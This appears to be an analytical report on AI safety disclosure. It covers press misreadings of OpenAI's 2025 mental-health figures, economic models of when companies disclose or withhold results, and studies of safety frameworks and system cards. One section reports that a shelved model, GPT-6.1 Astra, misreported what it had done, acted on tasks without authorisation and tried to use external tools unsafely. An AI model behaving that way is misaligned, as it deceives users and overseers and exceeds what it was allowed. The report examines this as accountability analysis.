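OpenAI's post gives percentages of users and messages, but not numbers of people. Journalists calculated those from Sam Altman's statement earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Wired and Platformer arrived at the same totals.

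| OpenAI's estimate, as a share of weekly users | Multiplied by 800 million | Range from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 560,000 | 520,000 to 600,000 |
| 0.15% with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 1.2 million | 1.16 to 1.24 million |
| 0.15% with potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 1.2 million | 1.16 to 1.24 million |

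The ranges in the last column reflect only the rounding of the percentages, and errors in OpenAI's detector could matter far more. The totals cover a single week, and multiplying them by 52 would not give a figure for the year, because the same person may show signs in many weeks.

A larger number, 2.4 million, came from adding two of these groups together. Wired at first gave a combined figure for suicidal planning and emotional attachment. On 28 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement, it split the figure into two groups of about 1.2 million each and added a note explaining the change. The note omits the old number, but the two parts add up to 2.4 million. Landymore, who credited Wired with the arithmetic, wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. This counted the emotionally attached users as suicidal and doubled the figure. Readers could have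 caught the mistake from his article, which also gave the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning, since 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

Even as a combined total, 2.4 million is too high, because some users belong to both groups.

Other outlets multiplied correctly but changed the description of who was counted. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI had counted those separately. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described the 560,000 as users turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI had counted people who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and someone in a manic episode may not think they need help.

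Landymore linked the same 560,000 people to "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that a chatbot encourages. The term implies a cause, which OpenAI's figure doesn't measure. Some of these people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, and others may have become ill while using it. The estimate can't separate these two groups, which matters for judging how much harm the product does.

The suicide figure also lost its qualifications. V2 Radio, carrying a Sky News report, wrote that 1.2 million people a week have conversations indicating that they are planning to take their own lives. OpenAI had written "potential suicidal planning or intent" about messages that its system flagged, and an unknown share of those flags were false alarms.

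Some mental health professionals thought that OpenAI's public statements understated the risk. Altman had written on X that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarised a New York Times investigation, clinicians responded that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range is about 70 to 200 times OpenAI's 0.07%, but both can be true because OpenAI estimated how many users show signs in a given week, while the clinicians meant people who might be vulnerable at some point. Five percent of 800 million users is 40 million people, and nearly all of them could go through an ordinary week without showing detectable signs. A low weekly percentage is therefore poor evidence that few users are at risk.

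The percentages also remained in use long after the week they described. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users to get 1.35 million, noting that the result depended on the user count. The additional 150,000 people come entirely from the larger number of users. OpenAI had since changed its models, and it had warned from the start that the estimates could change materially. Platformer had hoped for updated data within six months to a year, and ten months later Michigan Public was still using the original percentage.

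Headlines like these also make OpenAI look worse than companies that publish less. The Windows Central writer knew of no other AI company of that size that had shared such data. If Google, Meta or xAI had as many users in distress but didn't publish the percentage, reporters couldn't use it to calculate a total. Moore's *Over one million people speak to ChatGPT about suicide every week* set OpenAI's figures beside an investigation by his own outlet, LBC, which found that xAI's chatbot Grok gave out detailed suicide instructions. OpenAI's figure describes users, while LBC's finding describes a chatbot's answers, so comparing them can't show which product is more dangerous.

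Executives at other companies spoke about the problem without giving numbers. Windows Central quoted a personal blog post in which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, said he was increasingly concerned about "psychosis risk". His main worry was that many people would come to believe that AI systems are conscious and would campaign for their rights. Readers cannot learn from this prediction about society how often Microsoft's own chatbot gives a bad answer to a delusional user.

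### How a test score became a failure rate

Two outlets drew different conclusions from one of OpenAI's test results. On hard prompts about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's answers compliant. The Decoder described this and the scores in the other two areas as "substantial progress". The Sky News report on V2 Radio inferred from the same 91% that tens of thousands of people were potentially being exposed to content that could worsen their mental health.

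Others repeated the inference with more certainty. Moore dropped the word "potentially" and wrote that the score "would leave" tens of thousands with an undesirable response. Mediafax, a Romanian outlet that cited Sky News, reported that OpenAI had admitted its tools fail to guide vulnerable people to help, such as emergency phone lines, in 9% of cases. OpenAI had written only that the model may not behave as intended "in some rare cases".

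OpenAI's staff picked prompts that were likely to produce bad answers, so the 9% can't be a failure rate among users. It also doesn't measure referrals to helplines, because the grader rated each answer on several safety conditions, and an answer could recommend a helpline but fail for another reason. The arithmetic is also wrong, since 9% of 1.2 million people is 108,000, which is more than "tens of thousands".

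The true number could also match or exceed the press figure. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users fall short, and each of these users receives ten replies in a week. If failures are independent, about 9.6% of the users (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would see at least one bad reply. This result is close to the press figure only by coincidence. With two replies per user, the share would be about 2%. Journalists knew neither the failure rate nor the number of replies per user, so they could not calculate how many people were affected.

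The layout of OpenAI's post made the misreading easier. The warning that error rates on the tests don't represent average use comes in an introductory section, several paragraphs above the results. OpenAI repeated a version of it next to the 92% for mental health, reminding readers that the task was challenging by design. It added no such reminder to the 91% for self-harm and suicide, the figure Sky News reported, and qualified it only with the word "challenging".

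Other errors favoured OpenAI. Tech Digest wrote that GPT-5 now gave desirable responses to mental health prompts 65% more effectively than before, but OpenAI had claimed 65% fewer bad answers. If bad answers fell from 20% to 7%, good answers rose from 80% to 93%, an increase of only about 16%. The two claims match only if exactly half of the earlier answers were bad, in which case bad answers would fall from 50% to 17.5% and good answers would rise by 65%, from 50% to 82.5%. Tech Digest couldn't know whether the claims matched without the starting rate.

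### "Mitigated", and a demand for proof

On 14 October 2025, nearly two weeks before OpenAI published these figures, Altman announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, responded in a New York Times essay that OpenAI should prove it had mitigated the problems. He believed that the company wanted its products to be safe, but he found little evidence for Altman's claim. DT Next's *Moral hazard* reproduces his argument.

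Whether the later figures support Altman's claim depends on what he meant by "mitigate". A drop of 65% to 80% in non-compliant answers supports him if he meant only that OpenAI had reduced the problem, provided the company's own measurements are sound. If he meant that the problem had become too small to worry about, he would have needed to know how many bad answers remained and what happened to the people who received them. In his announcement, he used the claim to justify looser rules on erotica, which suggests the second meaning, and the October documents don't establish that.

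This wasn't the first time OpenAI had announced progress before publishing the details. At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, a company representative said the model handled mental health scenarios better and that OpenAI would have more to say soon, IEEE Spectrum reported. In October, OpenAI published the August version's score on the hard mental health prompts, which was 27%. That score doesn't disprove the claim, because OpenAI gave no score for an older model on the same test. But reporters at the briefing heard about progress without learning how much room for improvement was left.

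Adler wanted OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. He called the October statistics a small step and objected that they left out historical comparisons. This objection is only partly fair, because OpenAI did compare the quality of ChatGPT's answers before and after the update. But it gave no earlier estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning or psychosis, so readers couldn't tell whether those numbers were rising or falling.

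A history of such estimates would be less useful than Adler's objection suggests, because the share of users in distress could rise if ChatGPT harms people, if more people in distress turn to it, or if OpenAI's detector improves. The number of bad answers per thousand sensitive conversations, measured the same way each quarter, would test Altman's claim more directly. OpenAI hasn't promised to publish either series. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company for not committing to regular updates and for not describing in detail how it identified the conversations. Georgetown Law also questioned how independent the clinicians in OpenAI's network were and whether they could influence what the company does.

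Adler had also warned, in an earlier post that Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that AI companies usually share information suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". Raicu noted that the subtitle of OpenAI's October post claims a 65% to 80% reduction. But OpenAI's post also contained estimates that produced very unflattering headlines, so a preference for favorable figures can't explain everything in it.

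Adler's claims need the same scrutiny as Altman's. He wrote, for example, that OpenAI could have checked for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, with less than $10 worth of computing power. Other researchers can check this by running a sycophancy test and reporting what it costs. He also recalled a 2021 analysis in which more than 30% of players' conversations in a role-playing game built on OpenAI's technology were explicitly lewd. This is harder to check. His former job put him in a good position to know, but the essay doesn't identify the analysis, so readers have only his word for it.

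OpenAI's replies to the criticism came before Adler's essay and dealt mostly with other matters. According to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that the change did not loosen its mental health safeguards. A company statement described an age prediction system that would treat users as minors when it couldn't confirm their age. This responded to critics who worried about children and erotica, but it didn't address Adler's point that adults with mental health problems could form intense attachments to a chatbot and that OpenAI hadn't shown this risk to be under control.

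### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, the OpenAI executive who had taken over safety systems after Heidecke, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reports its work to users. The Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* printed these quotations along with OpenAI's confirmation.

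*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that Jain also spoke of a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explained it as a choice between a persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised actions. Training a model not to give up on difficult tasks may also make it keep going when it should stop and ask for permission. This explanation is plausible, but no outlet reported a test that varied the model's persistence and measured the effect on its obedience.

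The Journal added more serious details. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, an early Reuters version of the story, relayed that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had at times failed to say accurately what it had or hadn't done. It had also gone ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe. Jain's published quotations don't contain the word "deception", and her phrase about how the model communicates could cover an honest error in a progress report as well as an attempt to mislead. The retellings don't show whether "deception" was her word, the name of an OpenAI test, or the Journal's summary.

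None of these reports printed a score. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Journal didn't identify them. "More deceptive" would be true whether the rate of false reports had risen from 1% to 1.2% or from 1% to 30%. Most people would probably find it sensible to shelve a model after the larger increase, but after the smaller one they would want to know why OpenAI set its threshold where it did.

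The bar itself is unknown. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, while Jain was talking about whether a model does only what the user has allowed. OpenAI's promise to publish test results applies to major releases, so a cancelled model would not normally get a system card. As a result, the public knows much more about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered safe enough to release, than about the model it held back.

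Some retellings made the decision sound milder, and others made it sound more dramatic. Mint's headline said OpenAI was pausing the release, but its first sentence said the company had scrapped it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* described "systemic issues" with deceptive behaviour, which sounds much more serious than "didn't quite meet the bar". The same article reported that OpenAI would continue training from the underlying model for later GPT-6 versions. If so, OpenAI abandoned a product but kept much of the work behind it, which neither "paused" nor "cancelled" describes very well.

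The reports also differed on the story's source. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credited the New York Times, while the others credited the Wall Street Journal. Both newspapers may have covered it, but readers who want to find out who first used the word "deception" need to know which article to open.

### What reporters can check before they publish

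Most readers got the GPT-6.1 story through an exclusive in the Journal. Its reporters could question Jain, but competitors had to either wait or repeat the Journal's account. Reuters published a version before OpenAI had replied to its request for comment, and said so. Later that day, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which gave other outlets a second source for the central fact. The claims about deception still depended on the Journal's account of tests that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect.

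At a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Reporters can quote such a belief accurately even if they can't test it. Companies often hold briefings under an embargo, which means reporters receive material early and agree not to publish until a set time. This gives them longer to read, but if they have also agreed not to share the material, they can't ask an independent expert whether the tests support the claim.

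A document published on launch day may not be final either. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its alignment section six days later. The company added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training, and how that training related to its honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The relationship matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and behave differently elsewhere. Anyone who wrote about Astra's alignment on launch day did not have these caveats, and few readers would return to a system card a week later to look for changes.

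Reporters can do even less with a written statement, because they can't ask a follow-up question on the spot. During the dispute over erotica in October 2025, OpenAI sent CNBC a statement about helping users in crisis reach emergency services. It described work in progress, so CNBC had no result to check. Fortune (2025) had received no reply from OpenAI by the time it published, so it quoted the statement sent to CNBC.

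Reporters could have caught the errors in the October 2025 coverage despite these formats, because OpenAI had published its post and addendum in full. Within an hour, a reporter could have found the warning about error rates, noticed that suicidal planning and emotional attachment were separate groups, and multiplied 0.15% by 800 million. Finding out how many of the flagged users were really in danger would have required OpenAI's data, which reporters could not have obtained even with a later deadline.

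## Theory: when a company gains by disclosing and when by staying silent

OpenAI reported a 65% cut in bad answers but not the failure rates behind it, which it must have known. Economists have studied since the early 1980s what outsiders should conclude when a seller withholds something it knows. Their models deal with apples, diamonds and company accounts, so they apply to safety scores only to the extent that AI labs fit the models' assumptions.

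### Why silence can count as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may print the number, a vaguer statement or nothing, but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would earn more by printing "at least seven" than "at least six", so buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. By the same reasoning, they take a blank label to mean an empty box.

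The same reasoning works for safety. Suppose that AI companies' true safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100, that each company knows its own score, and that publishing it is free. If every company kept quiet, readers would guess 50 for each of them. Any company above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 25, so companies between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. Readers' guess for the remaining silent companies drops to 12.5, then to 6.25. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

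Algebra gives the same answer. If all companies below some threshold T stay silent, readers guess T/2 for them. A company exactly at T must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T = T/2, which holds only when T is 0.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom pointed out that this version makes the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

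Unravelling can happen without competition. Grossman assumed a monopolist seller who would never meet the buyer again, to make hiding information as tempting as possible. AI labs have rivals and sell new models to the same customers every few months, so in this respect they have more reason to be open than his seller did. If his other assumptions also held, a law against lying would be enough to make companies disclose, and a law requiring them to publish would add nothing.

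### When publishing has a cost

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 paper by Verrecchia on company managers added a cost of disclosure. According to Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, in both models a company at the threshold between publishing and staying silent must do equally well either way, after paying the cost if it publishes.

On the safety scale, let publishing cost a company as much as losing 10 points of perceived safety. A company at T gets T − 10 if it publishes and T/2 if it doesn't:

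T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20

Companies below 20 stay silent, and readers assume each of them is at 10, which is their true average. Publishing costs 10, so a company at 15 would net only 5 by publishing and does better by staying silent. A company at 30 nets 20, so it publishes. The threshold is always twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 or more nobody publishes.

Noisy tests make silence more common. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) explains that Verrecchia later showed that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it hurts the firm more. If a test is so noisy that readers move their guess only half as far from 50 as the score does, their guesses run from 25 to 75. The condition becomes T − 10 = (25 + T)/2, which gives a threshold of 45. With the same cost, 40% of companies stay silent instead of 20%.

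For an AI lab, the cost of disclosure depends on what it publishes. Publishing a percentage that staff have already calculated costs almost nothing, but publishing the test prompts could help attackers and let rivals copy them. The cost models therefore explain missing methods better than missing scores. They may also explain some delays. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, notes that the commercial value of a secret can fade with time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure, so a company may later publish what it withheld at first.

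Disclosure can leave companies worse off as a group. In the example with a cost of 10, readers' average guess across all companies is 50 whether or not anyone publishes. But the 80% of companies that publish each lose 10 points, an average loss of 8 across all companies. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, and that governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure. He advised caution, because his result seems to depend on assuming that sellers can't misrepresent quality. The result is also hard to apply to AI safety, where a published test result can help researchers and other developers prevent harm to people who never bought the product.

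### When the company may have no evidence

Managers also withhold information that would cost them little to release, and Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can say nothing, and buyers can't distinguish that seller from one whose test was inconclusive.

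To find the threshold, take 200 companies. Half of them have no evidence, and their true safety averages 50. The other 100 know their scores, which range evenly from 0 to 100, so T of them fall below the threshold and average T/2. Readers see 100 + T silent companies and guess their overall average. At the threshold, that guess equals the company's own score:

(100 × 50 + T × T/2) ÷ (100 + T) = T

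Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. Informed companies below 41.4 stay silent, even though publishing is free and every reader reasons correctly.

| Share of companies without evidence | Informed companies stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |

If readers believe that one company in ten has no evidence, almost a quarter of the others gain by hiding their results. The threshold for publishing always stays below the average score of 50, so a company with an above-average result always publishes. Concealment hurts companies without evidence, because readers can't tell them apart from companies that are hiding a bad score. In the example with 200 companies, readers assume a score of 41.4 for every silent company. On average, that is 8.6 points too low for a company that had no test and about 20.7 points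 too high for one that concealed a bad score.

Smith advises using Dye's model only where investors can't tell whether managers have the information. By that standard, the model doesn't explain why OpenAI left out its failure rates in October 2025, since the company must have estimated them. OpenAI may have omitted them because of commercial or legal costs, because they looked bad, or because it thought few readers would ask. The model better fits OpenAI's silence about how distressed users fared after their conversations, because the company may never have collected that evidence.

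Dye's model also assumes that a company lacks evidence only by chance, whereas a lab can choose not to run a test. A lab's claim to have no evidence is less believable if its safety framework commits it to particular tests. If a lab has promised to test for biological risk and publishes nothing about it, readers have good reason to suspect that it skipped the test or disliked the result.

### Claims that nobody can check

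Grossman's result applies only to claims that a third party can verify cheaply. A claim about a diamond's weight qualifies. Grossman gives a doctor's claim, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", as an example of one that doesn't, because nobody can settle what "best" means. Altman's statement that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems has the same problem. Economists call such claims, which cost nothing to make and which nobody can check, cheap talk.

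Cheap talk can carry some information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

For example, imagine a company that wants readers to rate its model exactly 10 points too high. It wouldn't want more than that, because people who trusted the model far too much would get hurt and complain. Such a company can send at most two believable messages, "low" and "high". Call the boundary between them B. Readers guess B/2 when they hear "low" and (B + 100)/2 when they hear "high". A company at the boundary wants a guess of B + 10, which must lie halfway between the two:

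B/2 + 25 = B + 10, so B = 30

A company that scores 30 would like readers to guess 40, but they can only guess 15 or 65, and both are 25 points away from that. Even if a company claimed to score exactly 83, readers would learn only that its score was above 30. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers would learn nothing from its claims.

Most published safety figures fall between these two models. Outsiders can't directly check a percentage in a system card, but a false one could lead to a lawsuit, or a former employee could expose it. Smith likewise mentions auditors and litigation as keeping disclosures truthful. These checks do more to deter invented numbers than flattering definitions of "safe".

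Grossman offered another solution for qualities that are hard to verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but everyone can see when it breaks down, so a full warranty protects the buyer however well the car is built. A seller who offers less makes buyers suspicious. An AI lab could similarly promise to compensate users for specified failures. But Grossman assumed that customers couldn't affect the chance of failure, whereas a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on what its users type. A warranty would also do little for victims who aren't customers, or for harms too large for the company to pay for.

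### Readers who don't distrust silence enough

Every result so far assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game. Senders had private information, which they could disclose or withhold, and receivers, who lacked that information, had to act. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs, to compare them with their actions.

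Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

A few trusting readers are enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose again that publishing is free and every company knows its score, but that half the readers are trusting and guess 50 for any silent company, while the other half reason correctly and guess T/2. If companies care about the average guess, the threshold solves 25 + T/4 = T, so companies scoring below about 33 stay silent. If only one reader in five is trusting, the threshold is still about 17.

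People who read about AI safety rarely find out what a company left undisclosed. A buyer can open a box of apples with a blank label and see what is inside, but someone who read that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra got no test scores and may never see them. Regulators and specialist reporters have more chances to learn because they compare many system cards, but only when a missing result later comes out. The experiment can't show how large the effect is among readers of safety figures, whose stakes and knowledge differ from those of the laboratory participants.

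### The best of ten measures

A company that publishes something can still choose what to publish. Milgrom studied a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations, as a busy reader might remember one percentage from a long document. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable observations. The buyer expects this and assumes the unreported observations are no better than the worst reported one.

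A reader who takes the best figure at face value will be misled even if the company reports it accurately. Suppose that ten independent measures estimate the same true safety level, with random errors that follow the same bell curve. A measure picked in advance would be right on average, but the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. If the true level is 80 and the typical error is 4 points, the highest measure will average about 86. It will fall below 80 only if all ten measures err downwards, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

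| Measures to choose from | Average overstatement by the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If a company tries ten measures of safety and publishes only the most favorable result, readers need to know how many it tried to correct for the selection without guessing. If two equally safe companies publish one figure each, and one chose its measure in advance while the other chose after seeing its results, the second will usually look safer.

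Real safety measures rarely fit this example. Tests that share prompts or an automated grader tend to err in the same direction, so one score is less likely to stand out by luck. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the overstatement from ten measures is half as large as it would be with independent errors. Different tests may also measure different things, so a high score on self-harm can reflect a real strength. OpenAI's October 2025 blog post is a mild case of selection, because the declines it left out were in the addendum.

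### Reasons to publish bad news

Managers forecast bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain, according to a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent.

AI labs have reasons both to disclose and to stay silent. Readers may trust a company's good results more if it has also reported bad ones, as Anthropic did in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In court, a published warning can help a company answer the charge that it hid a danger, but it also gives plaintiffs proof that the company knew. Openness could also help a lab recruit safety researchers, who may prefer an employer that publishes uncomfortable findings. None of the economic papers measured these effects at AI labs.

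A company may also disclose to influence regulation. If it describes a danger in detail, it can help shape the rules against that danger, and it may gain if those rules cost its rivals more. Where the law already requires a report, models of voluntary disclosure no longer explain why the company publishes, though they may still help explain how much it says beyond the minimum.

The models also apply only if everyone agrees on which news is good, but a report of dangerous capabilities can be both good and bad news. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it warned the public about a risk and, in the same sentence, told customers and investors that the model was unusually capable. A company might eagerly publish such a result but withhold a poor score on mental health, which does not make its model look capable. Companies may also withhold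 good news. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news may provoke another party to act against the firm, so the firm sometimes discloses only moderate results. A lab that expected regulators to restrict its most capable model would have a similar reason to keep quiet about that model's capabilities.

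## Studies of the published documents: what is reported and what is missing

Economic models can explain why a company would withhold a safety result, but not which results companies withhold. Researchers have looked for those missing results by reading the published documents closely. Some score the text against a checklist, some compare it with an older version, and others check whether an outsider could repeat the tests. They work mostly from public text, so their scores describe what a company has written, not how safe its models are.

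### What companies promise to publish

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that had appeared. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, took 65 criteria from a risk management scheme based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with less credit for tentative wording such as "we may consider" than for commitments such as "we will". A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0%, one that covers it partially gets 25%, and one that covers it well gets 75%.

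Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. The median was 18%, but that leaves out six companies, including Mistral, that had made the Seoul promise and published nothing. Counting those six as zero would have lowered the median to about 14%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. They take it as a sign that companies could do much better without inventing anything new. The figure is probably a little too high, because it combines the highest of twelve scores on each of the 65 criteria. An overly generous score for one company could therefore raise the ceiling, while an overly harsh one usually would not lower it. But scoring errors alone are very unlikely to explain a ceiling three times the median.

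The criteria on disclosure matter most to readers of safety figures. OpenAI promises to publish its test scope, results and reasoning only for "major deployments", and it decides which deployments those are. It can also redact or summarise what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues gave this promise 75%. They gave OpenAI 64% on a broader measure of openness about test results, noting that it had not committed to alerting anyone if a model reached the Critical level. When GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026, OpenAI did announce it, although its framework did not require it to.

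Google DeepMind scored 25% for disclosure, because its framework lists the capabilities it tracks without committing the company to publish system cards. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

A second set of scores comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The table shows the index's summer 2026 grades beside the SaferAI scores.

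| Company | SaferAI, whole framework | SaferAI, promise to disclose risk assessments | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | C | B- |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | F | D |

Google DeepMind shares more than its framework promises, and xAI shares less. SaferAI scored only what companies promised, while the index also covers what they did.

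SaferAI excluded system cards because they describe a single point in time and vary in length, so including them would favour companies that publish a lot. As a result, scores are too low for companies with good habits but vague frameworks, and too high for companies that break detailed promises. The method also can't detect a badly designed process, because a company earns credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI disclosed in the study that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

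### System cards that came late or not at all

xAI scored 75% for the promise to disclose, and no company scored higher. Its framework committed it to sharing test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It therefore had results that it hadn't published. xAI published a model card in August.

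xAI's framework changed during the same months. A draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 didn't. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI may have had a good reason to remove them, such as a poorly chosen test, but it published no account of the revision that readers could use to judge.

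OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, later argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more capable than o3, for which OpenAI had published a card. His argument is reasonable for catastrophic risk but weaker for everyday harms, since a less capable model can still give dangerous advice to someone in distress. OpenAI later put some of GPT-4.1's results on its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page it opened in May 2025.

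Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which Google thought could wait because the release was experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later and a longer technical report in June. By then many people had used the model, and calling it experimental had not changed their risk.

OpenAI and Google each relied on a category that the company itself defines. A promise to publish a card for every "frontier" model covers only the models that the company counts as frontier, so readers can hold the company to it only if they know the definition before the release.

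### Tests that disappear

OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub to keep results up to date between system cards. The page covers problems such as harmful content, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and hallucinations. OpenAI says it shows only some of its tests there and replaces tests once its models score close to 100%.

Replacing such a test makes sense for the staff, who learn little from another score of 99%, but it makes safety harder to track over time. Suppose model A fails 10% of an old test and its successor, model B, fails 1%. The company then introduces a harder test, on which B fails 30% and the next model, C, fails 15%. A chart that joined the two tests would show failures jumping from 1% to 30%, although both figures are for model B.

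Readers can link the two tests through model B only if C improved as much on the old test as on the new one. In that case, the 90% fall in failures from A to B on the old test and the 50% fall from B to C on the new one would put C's failure rate 95% below A's. But C might fail 5% of the old test, five times as often as B, and nobody outside the company would find out once the company had dropped the old test.

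OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by running older models on each new test, as it did in October 2025 with the August version of GPT-5. It could also keep running a sample of the old prompts. A saturated test shows little about progress, but it is an easy way to find out whether a new model has got worse.

The hub publishes only a "subset" of OpenAI's test results, and visitors don't know how many tests the company ran, so they can't tell whether the published results are typical or the most favourable. Researchers who study the documents can't tell either, because they never see the unpublished results. The people who prepare the reports may know which results the staff considered and dropped. David Robinson, for example, led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned in October 2026. Outsiders would still need the drafts to confirm what someone in his position said.

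### Promises that change between versions

Companies also revise the frameworks themselves. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026, Oxford Internet Institute) measured how much of this revision a reader could discover from the company's own explanation. The study traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. It counted a change as material if it affected, for example, when a commitment applies, who must act, how firmly the company binds itself or what it will disclose.

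xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Companies clearly announced 140 of them. For another 134 they mentioned only the general kind of commitment, without telling readers what had changed or in which direction. They didn't mention the remaining 118 at all. Zhu reports two rates of silent revision, depending on how one treats the vague announcements:

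strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

One change was to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research, which had referred to a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The lack of a number will make it harder for outsiders to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

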